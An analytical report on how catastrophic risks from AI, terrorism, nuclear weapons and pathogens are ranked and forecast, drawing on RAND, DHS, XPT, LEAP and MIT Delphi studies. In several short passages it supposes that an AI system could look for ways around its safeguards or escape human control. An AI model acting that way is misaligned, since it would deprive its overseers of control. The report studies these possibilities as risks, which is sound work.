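In May 2013, RAND asked 528 members of a nationally representative internet panel to rank the same ten hazards. Respondents saw a short description and a table of data for the hazards but did not discuss them. They ranked terrorist bombings first and a nuclear detonation second. They ranked a cyberattack on infrastructure fourth, while workshop participants had ranked it last.

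The survey's average ranks ran from 3.3 to 6.5, compared with 2.6 to 9.2 in the workshops. Random answers would have given every hazard an average of 5.5, so the narrow range shows how little the respondents agreed. The survey's ranking was also only weakly correlated with average deaths (0.35). People who reported exposure to a hazard tended to rank it higher, by about three places for hurricanes. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) concludes from the comparison that deliberation produces better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias.

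The timing of the survey weakens that conclusion. The workshops took place in autumn 2012, and the survey began three weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013. Some of the extra concern about bombings may therefore have come from the news rather than the lack of discussion. The attack is less likely to explain the gap on cyberattacks, which was the largest.

Judging a ranking by how well it matches the summary sheets is also somewhat circular. The workshop procedure tells participants to compare their rankings with one calculated from the sheets, so a closer match is almost guaranteed. The match shows that participants used the sheets, but the information in them could still be wrong.

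Greater concern about terrorism is not necessarily a mistake. Friedman (2014) asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 life-threatening risks. He argues that their priorities mainly reflect their views on which victims deserve more protection and where government should intervene, rather than errors about the size of the dangers. Simple arithmetic can separate the two explanations. Someone who considered a death from terrorism twice as bad as a death from a natural hazard would count the 230 yearly deaths as 460, which is more than the total for earthquakes, hurricanes and tornadoes but far less than the figure for influenza. A person with those values who still ranked bombings above influenza would need another reason.

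### How Homeland Security adapted the method

The US Department of Homeland Security used a version of the deliberative method for ranking risks to compare threats that cross the US border, including terrorism, smuggling, disease and invasive species. Officials wanted to know which risks stood out from the rest, but an ordinary ranking doesn't show how far apart the risks are. Risks ranked first, second and third might have sizes of 100, 95 and 90, or of 100, 2 and 1. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the department added a step that converted the ranks to a ratio scale, on which a score of 20 means twice the risk of a score of 10. This makes the results more useful for setting budgets, but it requires harder judgments from the people ranking the risks.

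DHS commissioned RAND to describe 28 threats and hazards in a standard format for the department's wider strategic planning. Congress's audit office had criticised the department's 2014 strategic review for documenting its methods too poorly for anyone to reproduce the results. The RAND team used the parts of the deliberative method that define and describe hazards, and left the ranking to later work. It added attributes for how often an event happens, how much warning there is and how precise the estimates are. Outsiders can check the method, but they cannot check the numbers because the completed summary sheets are not public.

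The list has seven kinds of terrorist attack and three kinds of cyberattack, but no entry for AI. AI would have been hard to include because one selection rule limited the list to events and persistent problems, leaving out things that make other hazards worse. That rule excluded climate change because it acts through floods and hurricanes. It would also have excluded AI that helped a terrorist make a pathogen, although a disaster caused directly by an AI system might have qualified.

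### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

An older approach is to calculate each risk with a formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

For a flood, threat is the chance that a river reaches a dangerous level in a given year, vulnerability is the chance that the levee then fails, and consequence is the resulting damage. If the chances are 1% and 20%, and the damage would be $500 million, multiplying the three gives a risk of $1 million a year. In the nineteenth century, engineers used this kind of calculation to forecast floods on the Thames. It works well for natural hazards because analysts have long records and can compare their predictions with what happened.

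The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calculated terrorism risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), an outside assessment requested by Congress, was produced by the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The council accepted the three terms as a way to organise information, but judged their product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Multiplying the terms assumes that changing one leaves the others alone, but terrorists, unlike a river held back by a levee, can study a defence and attack somewhere else.

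Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a group will attack a stadium, and an attack would have an 80% chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people. The risk is 80 expected deaths a year. If new security cuts the chance of success to 20%, the formula gives 20 deaths a year, an apparent saving of 60. But if the group switches to a railway station, where an attack has an 80% chance of success and would kill 700 people, the risk is 56 deaths a year and the real saving is only 24. The formula can also understate the saving, which would be 80 if the new security persuaded the group to give up.

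The National Research Council recommended modelling how attackers respond to defences, for example with game theory, instead of assigning fixed probabilities to attacks. It also advised the Department of Homeland Security not to combine terrorism and natural disasters into a single measure of risk, because the harms and the quality of the evidence differ too much. Qualitative comparisons could still help. The council was more optimistic about comparing ways to reduce risk, since one investment, such as a more resilient power grid, might limit the damage from both an attack and a storm.

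The objection also applies to AI. People who misuse an AI system can look for ways around its safeguards, just as terrorists look for weak targets. In the loss-of-control scenario, the system itself might look for ways around them. Multiplying the chance of a dangerous system by the chance that safeguards fail would give too low an estimate if more capable systems were also better at defeating safeguards.

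### RAND's 2024 assessment

When Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022, Willis and colleagues had to compare hazards with even less in common than floods and bombings. They assessed each hazard for the same four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because an event that killed relatively few people but made society ungovernable could still be a catastrophe.

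| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Severe damage to the environment, then deaths and social instability | Clear record of past eruptions, but incomplete |
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Possible human extinction | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions killed directly and billions indirectly; possible extinction | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
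| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower economic growth | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | No overall figure; natural pandemics becoming more likely | Mass illness and death, economic and social disruption | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Makes other catastrophes worse; could destabilise societies or leave humans without power | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

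Only some of these entries can be ranked by likelihood. Over the 30 years that Congress specified, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of an impact that devastates the whole planet is about 0.0003%. The range for nuclear war is so wide that nuclear war could rank almost anywhere. The table is therefore clearest about natural hazards, which Willis and colleagues do not expect to become more dangerous in the next decade. They think the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are increasing. They also expect AI risk to grow, but are too uncertain to say by how much.

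Willis and colleagues are more pessimistic than Ord in mentioning extinction from nuclear war, but they have low confidence in what is known about how any catastrophe might lead to extinction.

They described how each catastrophe might unfold and where people could intervene, rather than making probabilities the main basis of comparison. A probability for AI would rest on far weaker evidence than one for asteroids, and putting the two side by side would, in their words, "submerge more information than it would reveal". They expected even structured elicitation of expert judgment to be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks.

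Declining to estimate probabilities avoids false precision, but any division of a budget between AI safety and vaccine research still implies some view of how likely each disaster is. Without an explicit estimate, officials will use unstated ones that nobody can examine. If analysts gave a wide range of probabilities and explained their reasons, officials could at least see what they were assuming.

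Willis and colleagues classed asteroids and supervolcanoes as rare natural processes, and nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as human processes that people have lived with for decades or longer. AI was the only hazard they classed as a new human process, and it has no past catastrophe to study. Unlike an asteroid, AI also has benefits that have to be weighed against its harms.

AI is also the only hazard for which they list no response and recovery measures, because the ways it could cause harm are so uncertain. That seems too cautious given their finding that AI could make pandemics and nuclear war worse. Food stockpiles and faster vaccine development, which they recommend for those disasters, would help whether or not AI had contributed.

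That finding also means the six entries overlap. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 10% without AI and 12% with it. An analyst could assign the extra two percentage points to pandemics or to AI, but assigning them to both would count the same deaths twice.

Terrorism has no entry in the assessment because it is not one of the six hazards Congress named in the law. It appears mainly as a possible cause of pandemics. Most terrorist attacks would fall far short of the law's threshold of setting back civilisation worldwide. Readers therefore cannot use the assessment to decide whether AI or terrorism is the greater danger.

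### AI beside terrorism in national assessments

National risk assessments also tend to assess the two separately. An earlier one, DHS's 2011 *Strategic National Risk Assessment*, covered "known threats and hazards" that could test the country's preparedness. That wording suits bombings and hurricanes better than an unprecedented disaster.

| Assessment | Terrorism | AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's list for DHS, 2018 | Seven kinds of attack | No entry |
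| RAND's global assessment, 2024 | No separate entry | One of six hazards |
| UK *National Risk Register*, 2026 | Scored for likelihood and impact | A "chronic" risk, assessed separately |

The UK comes closest to covering both AI and terrorism, although it does not put them on the same scale. It labels AI a "chronic" risk, meaning a slow-acting one. That label fits lost jobs or the gradual spread of misinformation, but a sudden loss of control over an AI system would be an event, which officials could in principle score the same way as an attack.

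To compare AI risks directly with terrorism, a government would have to define specific AI events using the same period and threshold it uses for terrorist attacks. It could ask, for instance, how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack and a conventional bombing each are to kill at least 200 people within two years. Covering more capable future AI systems would require a longer period.

### A summary sheet for AI

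None of the ten hazards in the workshops was AI. The table sketches what the first page of its summary sheet could look like, using some of the same attributes and again counting only harm to the United States. The low and high estimates of yearly deaths use the 0.1% and 25% chances of extinction by 2100 from the sceptical and worried groups in the project that Karger described. With a US population of about 340 million and 75 years from 2025 to 2100, the averages are:

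Low: 0.001 × 340 million ÷ 75 = about 4,500 deaths a year

High: 0.25 × 340 million ÷ 75 = about 1.1 million deaths a year

| Attribute | Entry for AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year, from extinction only | 4,500 to 1.1 million | Judgment: forecasts by two opposed groups |
| Most deaths in one event | Far below 1 million so far; in theory the whole population | Data for the past, judgment for the maximum |
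| Greatest economic damage | No defensible figure | Too little modelling |
| Duration of economic damage | Days to permanent | Judgment |
| Disruption of government | Low to high | Judgment |
| Natural or human-induced | Human-induced | Definition |
| Individual control over exposure | Low | Judgment |
| Time between exposure and health effects | Immediate to years | Judgment |
| Quality of scientific understanding | Low | Reviews that found little evidence |
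| Combined uncertainty | High | The 250-fold range in yearly deaths |

Even the sceptics' forecast would put AI slightly above pandemic influenza, the deadliest of the ten hazards by average deaths. The average could easily mislead participants, because 4,500 looks like a steady toll but represents a very small chance of everyone dying. The row for the most deaths in one event would help correct that impression.

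Estimates for some other hazards also vary widely. Lundberg and Willis found that the high estimate for some hazards was more than a thousand times the low one, and that estimates for terrorism were generally less precise than those for natural disasters. But their ranges ran from the lowest figure they could find to the highest, whereas the range for AI compares the typical views of two groups and would be wider if it included individual forecasts.

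A workshop using this sheet would probably disagree about AI, as the earlier ones did about nuclear terrorism, because the most important row depends on a disputed probability. The discussion could still show whether participants disagreed about that probability or about how much weight to give extinction.

The result would also depend on what the sheet covered. If it covered only loss of control, deaths from a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be counted on the sheet for biological attacks, and progress in AI might move terrorism up the ranking.

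## Forecasting tournaments and panels on AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is the most detailed attempt so far to collect forecasts of AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe in a single format. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). It ended a month before ChatGPT was released, so its results reflect opinion in 2022. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that began in 2025, is a better guide to current opinion, though its latest questions about catastrophe do not separate nuclear war from disease.

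### How the XPT worked

Karger, one of the organisers, told Rodriguez and Harris that earlier definitions of AI risk ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. His team spent about six months writing more precise ones. In the XPT, extinction means a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the results, points out that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

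The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that each included both groups. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning in writing at every stage. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

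Participants could win money for persuasive arguments and for accurate forecasts of nearer events. Questions about years after 2030 used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded them for predicting what other participants would say.

The organisers' funders worried that a debate about how to kill a tenth of humanity with a disease would spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered the questions about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no discussion and no written reasons.

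### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives median forecasts. In the expert columns, each danger has its own specialists, while the last row covers experts from all fields.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | – | 0.074% | 0.55% |
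| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The table has no expert figure for nuclear catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were most similar on nuclear war. Their forecasts were furthest apart on AI.

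Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They put the probability of extinction from AI at about 1/6 of the probability of a catastrophe from AI. The same ratio was 1/54 for nuclear weapons, 1/80 for engineered pathogens and about 1/560 for natural pathogens. The 2008 Oxford survey had the same pattern. In both cases, the reason is probably that an AI system could go on to attack the survivors of a catastrophe.

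Superforecasters also ranked nuclear and biological risks differently from Toby Ord. They considered extinction from nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, whereas Ord had put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at more than thirty times the risk from nuclear war. Existential risk, as Ord defines it, includes more than extinction, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

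The expert columns are harder to read as a ranking because different people supplied each row. About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, Karger recalled having only about ten nuclear experts, and seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. In the extinction column, engineered pathogens (1%) rank above nuclear weapons (0.55%). But Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that all the experts, pooled as one group, put biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons, for catastrophe and for extinction.

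These experts were not typical of their fields either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. According to figures that commenters on its announcement quoted from the full results, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives such risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he dealt with. The 12% and 3% figures are therefore best read as the views of people who study AI risk, not of AI researchers in general.

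The forecasts for separate causes do not add up to the totals. The superforecasters' median extinction forecasts for the four causes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% for all causes. The organisers asked about the total separately, and medians of different questions need not add up. Participants may also have allowed for dangers that the tournament did not name.

### The same forecasts at earlier dates

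The XPT asked about 2030 and 2050 as well as 2100, so it shows how the superforecasters' ranking changed with the time horizon.

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

Superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe fifty times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but only about twice as likely by 2100. They thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030, but that AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2050. AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe higher, at 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, and also expected most of the danger to come after 2030. Their 2030 figure was still lower than the superforecasters'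 0.5% for a nuclear catastrophe.

The XPT's nuclear figures may be too high. In the 2024 study of nuclear risk, a panel of 41 superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, about eighty times as many people, by 2050. Any event that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so a single group giving both estimates would be inconsistent. The panels, survey dates and deadlines differed. But halving the XPT's 4% estimate for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 would make it about equal to the estimate for AI.

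Participants who were better at predicting everyone else's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth, 16 superforecasters had medians of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, while five AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results for the institute, thinks it plausible that people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, but nobody has shown that they are. Superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted one another well, and many of them already knew one another's views.

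### Where participants would spend money

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything on catastrophic risk. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

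Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded. That would explain why superforecasters gave the next $10,000 to AI even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. When starting with no existing funding, they put nuclear risk first, which matched their forecasts. The same people can therefore rank risks differently by priority than by probability.

### Bioweapons used by states and by other groups

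The XPT had no separate entry for terrorism. The closest match was a set of questions about bioweapons that separated states from "non-state actors", meaning any person or organisation without an official link to a government. This category includes lone scientists as well as terrorist groups. Participants forecast the expected number of attacks by 2050.

| Toll of each attack | Experts: non-state | Experts: state | Superforecasters: non-state | Superforecasters: state |
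|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| At least 100,000 deaths | 0 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.15 |

If attacks occur independently and at a steady rate, an expected number of 1 means a 63% chance of at least one attack, and an expected number of 2 means an 86% chance. Those are high figures for attacks with so little precedent. Williams notes that no suspected non-state bioweapon attack has killed 1,000 people, and that one state did so in the twentieth century: Japan, in China during the Second World War. Most teams thought technology would make pathogens easier to make or modify, so more people could try.

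The ranking again depends on the death threshold. Superforecasters considered states and other groups equally likely to kill 1,000 people, but expected states to carry out about four times as many attacks with at least 100,000 deaths as other groups would.

Many participants doubted that anyone would want a biological weapon, because a disease is hard to aim, expensive to develop and may come back to the people who released it. They argued that bullets and bombs have none of these problems. Others replied that a government without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, and that a group that hoped to kill everyone would not care about aim. Participants still expected proliferation. The median forecast for the number of countries suspected of having bioweapons programmes by 2050 was seven among superforecasters and 10.5 among experts.

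The experts' zeros in the bottom row are hard to reconcile with their other answers. They gave a 3% chance that engineered pathogens would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 10.25% chance that they would kill more than 1%. The later deadline explains some of the gap. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that experts were thinking of routes the questions missed, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. Some may also have given the most likely number of attacks, which is zero, instead of the expected number, which would be zero only if an attack on that scale were impossible.

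These forecasts don't allow a direct ranking of bioterrorism against AI, because the bioweapons questions start at 1,000 deaths and end in 2050, while the AI questions start at the deaths of 10% of humanity.

### LEAP's ninth wave

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year series of surveys in which AI experts, superforecasters and the public give probabilities. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists a broad group of 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Another 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in that wave.

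The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and its results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The wave kept the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, but respondents had to assume a particular speed of AI progress up to 2030. AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

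| Median expert: AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve up to 2030 and by five at the later dates. Even in the rapid scenario, 90% of the risk up to 2100 comes after 2030.

The XPT's AI experts gave 12% for the same outcome by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of AI progress. LEAP's median was slightly lower, even assuming rapid progress. This difference cannot show that experts became less worried between 2022 and 2026, because LEAP has far more economists and policy researchers, while the XPT drew on people who already worked on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that over the previous nine months LEAP's own panel had raised its expectations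 of AI's impact.

A single median also leaves out a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts from the early waves came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Optimists and pessimists in the ninth wave agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead to protective rules.

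### AI's share of the total risk

Respondents in the ninth wave also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100. The institute divided each respondent's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes. The median ratio was 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

In the rapid scenario, dividing the two medians gives the same result, since 10% is two thirds of 15%. That need not happen. Here are two invented panels of three experts, both with medians of 10% for AI and 15% for any cause:

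| | AI catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1, expert A | 2% | 20% | 10% |
| Panel 1, expert B | 10% | 12% | 83% |
| Panel 1, expert C | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| **Panel 1, median** | **10%** | **15%** | **80%** |
| Panel 2, expert A | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| Panel 2, expert B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Panel 2, expert C | 12% | 14% | 86% |
| **Panel 2, median** | **10%** | **15%** | **25%** |

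The ratio of medians is 67% for both panels, but the median share is 80% for one and 25% for the other. The two measures differ because the expert with the middle forecast for AI may not be the one with the middle forecast for all causes. The median share is the right measure of how much of the danger a typical expert attributes to AI, because it compares each expert's AI forecast with that same expert's forecast for all causes.

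For the same reason, readers can't calculate a total from the share. Dividing the slow scenario's 2% by 30% gives about 7%, but the median forecast for all causes in that scenario could be well above or below that.

A share also doesn't show how large the risks are. Someone who gave AI 0.2% and all causes 0.3% would have the same 67% share as someone who gave 20% and 30%. The third left for other causes in the rapid scenario also can't be read as the view of specialists in those dangers, because the panelists were chosen for their knowledge of AI and its effects.

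Respondents also disagreed about what counts as AI risk. Those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave low shares considered the other dangers substantial on their own. The question asked for catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and it is unclear whether that includes a nuclear war started partly because of faulty AI advice. Two experts who expected the same wars and epidemics could therefore give different shares.

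### A much lower threshold

The ninth wave also included a question about a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 31% by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

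The superforecasters were more worried than the experts on this question, whereas in the XPT the experts were more worried about AI catastrophe. A person can consider a fatal power grid failure likely and the deaths of 800 million people very improbable. The grid failure requires only that people rely on imperfect software, while the deaths of 800 million people would require something much more capable or much more widely used.

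The lower threshold can also be met by either deaths or financial damage. A software failure that killed nobody would count if it caused $100 billion in damage, nearly five times all the losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. So at this threshold, they were thinking more about accidents and hacking than about terrorists with WMD.

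Fifty deaths is within the range of an ordinary terrorist bombing, so a matching question about terrorist attacks would allow a direct comparison.

### Conditional forecasts and cause

LEAP's two scenarios help to separate a dispute about how fast AI will improve from a dispute about how dangerous it would be. If rapid and slow progress were the only possibilities, an expert's overall forecast would be:

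P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe | rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe | slow)

Someone who puts the risk at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, should forecast an overall risk of 4%. A colleague who gives the same risk for each scenario but thinks rapid progress has a 75% chance should forecast 8%. Judged only by their overall forecasts, the colleague would seem twice as worried about AI, although the two disagree only about how fast it will progress.

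The forecasts do not show that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five, or that slowing it down would divide the risk by five. Worlds with rapid progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. Suppose that an arms race between great powers makes both rapid progress and catastrophe more likely, and that speed itself has no effect. The chance of catastrophe is 11% with an arms race and 1% without one. An arms race happens in 90% of rapid worlds and 10% of slow ones:

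Rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%

Slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures are LEAP's medians for 2100, but in this example a government that slowed AI without ending the arms race would not reduce the risk. The fivefold gap could also understate the effect of speed, if countries made rapid progress mainly when they had good safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute says its scenarios only "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Respondents' written reasons suggest they believe faster progress would itself raise the risk, since both optimists and pessimists mentioned the shorter time to adapt, but that belief could be wrong. Only one speed of progress will occur, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for any other speed. A question more useful to policymakers would specify the intervention, such as "If governments delayed the most capable systems by ten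 years and nothing else changed at first, what would the risk be?"

After the XPT, participants gave the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The question did not say that AI had to be the cause. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, the same as the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause with no assumption about AI. If participants took the later question literally, assuming general AI by 2070 may have made little difference to how likely they thought extinction was. Hadshar instead compares the later medians with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI, which were 0.225% for superforecasters and about 2% for experts, and finds that superforecasters' estimates more than quadrupled.

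## AI as a route to weapons and terrorism

Some respondents to LEAP's ninth wave could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part. This overlap between AI and other risks affects every list compared so far. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count as AI risk, as terrorism, or even as proliferation, because AI had given the group the means to make a biological weapon. Similarly, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a book chapter, treats military AI both as a possible catastrophic risk in its own right and as something that could worsen other such risks, especially where its use involves nuclear weapons.

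### One set of dangers, three rankings

The six dangers in this table and their probabilities are invented. Each figure is the chance, out of 1,000, that the event kills at least 1 million people within ten years, and at most one of the events can happen. The last three columns show where three counting rules place each event on a list with headings for AI, terrorism and WMD.

| Event | Chance in 1,000 | By actor | By weapon | By enabling technology |
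|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release a pathogen designed with AI | 3 | Terrorism | WMD | AI |
| Terrorists use a WMD without help from AI | 1 | Terrorism | WMD | Terrorism |
| Terrorists use AI to shut down power grids | 1 | Terrorism | Terrorism | AI |
| A state uses a WMD without help from AI | 2 | WMD | WMD | WMD |
| A state launches nuclear weapons on faulty AI advice | 1 | WMD | WMD | AI |
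| An AI system outside human control kills by other means | 2 | AI | AI | AI |

Counting by actor puts an event under terrorism if terrorists carried it out, under AI if an AI system acted on its own, and under WMD if a state used a weapon of mass destruction. Counting by weapon puts every event involving a WMD under WMD and sorts the rest by actor. Counting by enabling technology puts every event that relied on AI under AI and sorts the rest by actor.

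| Counting rule | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By actor | Terrorism, 5 | WMD, 3 | AI, 2 | 10 |
| By weapon | WMD, 7 | AI, 2 | Terrorism, 1 | 10 |
| By enabling technology | AI, 7 | WMD, 2 | Terrorism, 1 | 10 |

The total risk is the same under every rule, but the top-ranked danger is different under each. Two experts who agreed on every probability could therefore publish opposite rankings of AI and terrorism.

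Adding up the entries causes a further problem. Suppose three groups of specialists each count every event that involves their own subject. The terrorism specialists get 5, the WMD specialists 7 and the AI specialists 7, which makes 19, nearly twice the true total. To correct the sum, an analyst has to subtract what each pair of headings shares, then add back the one event that all three share:

5 + 7 + 7 − 4 − 4 − 4 + 3 = 10

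Without estimates of the shared parts, nobody can correct a published list this way.

Counting by enabling technology can also exaggerate how much danger AI adds. Suppose the terrorists in the first row would have had a 2 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and the other three events under AI could not have happened without it. AI then adds 5 in 1,000 to the total, not 7. A government deciding what to spend on AI safety needs the smaller figure. It should also expect the benefits of different policies to overlap, because if an attack needs both a willing group and an AI system, either police or AI developers could prevent it.

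### The MIT and Queensland Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 risks from AI with one another. The team, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

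For each risk, participants spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. An outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, caused more than $100 billion in losses or did comparable intangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Participants judged each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

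The table gives the average chance of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk from AI | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
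| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The figure for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the risk closest to loss of control, fell from about 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. The drop from 21% to 12% therefore shows that participants thought the risk could be reduced, but not which measures would reduce it.

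The two risks with the highest figures overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to write malware, develop weapons (including WMD) or cause mass harm with them. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, a system with the wrong goals or an accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that AI help in making a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two could be from 21.5%, if one risk lies wholly inside the other, to 42.5%, if they never coincide.

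MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, begins with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. It would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but they share causes and are probably correlated.

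The study has no separate figure for terrorism. The weapons category includes both governments' autonomous weapons programmes and lone individuals with a commercial chatbot, so a reader can't tell how much of the 21% comes from terrorists.

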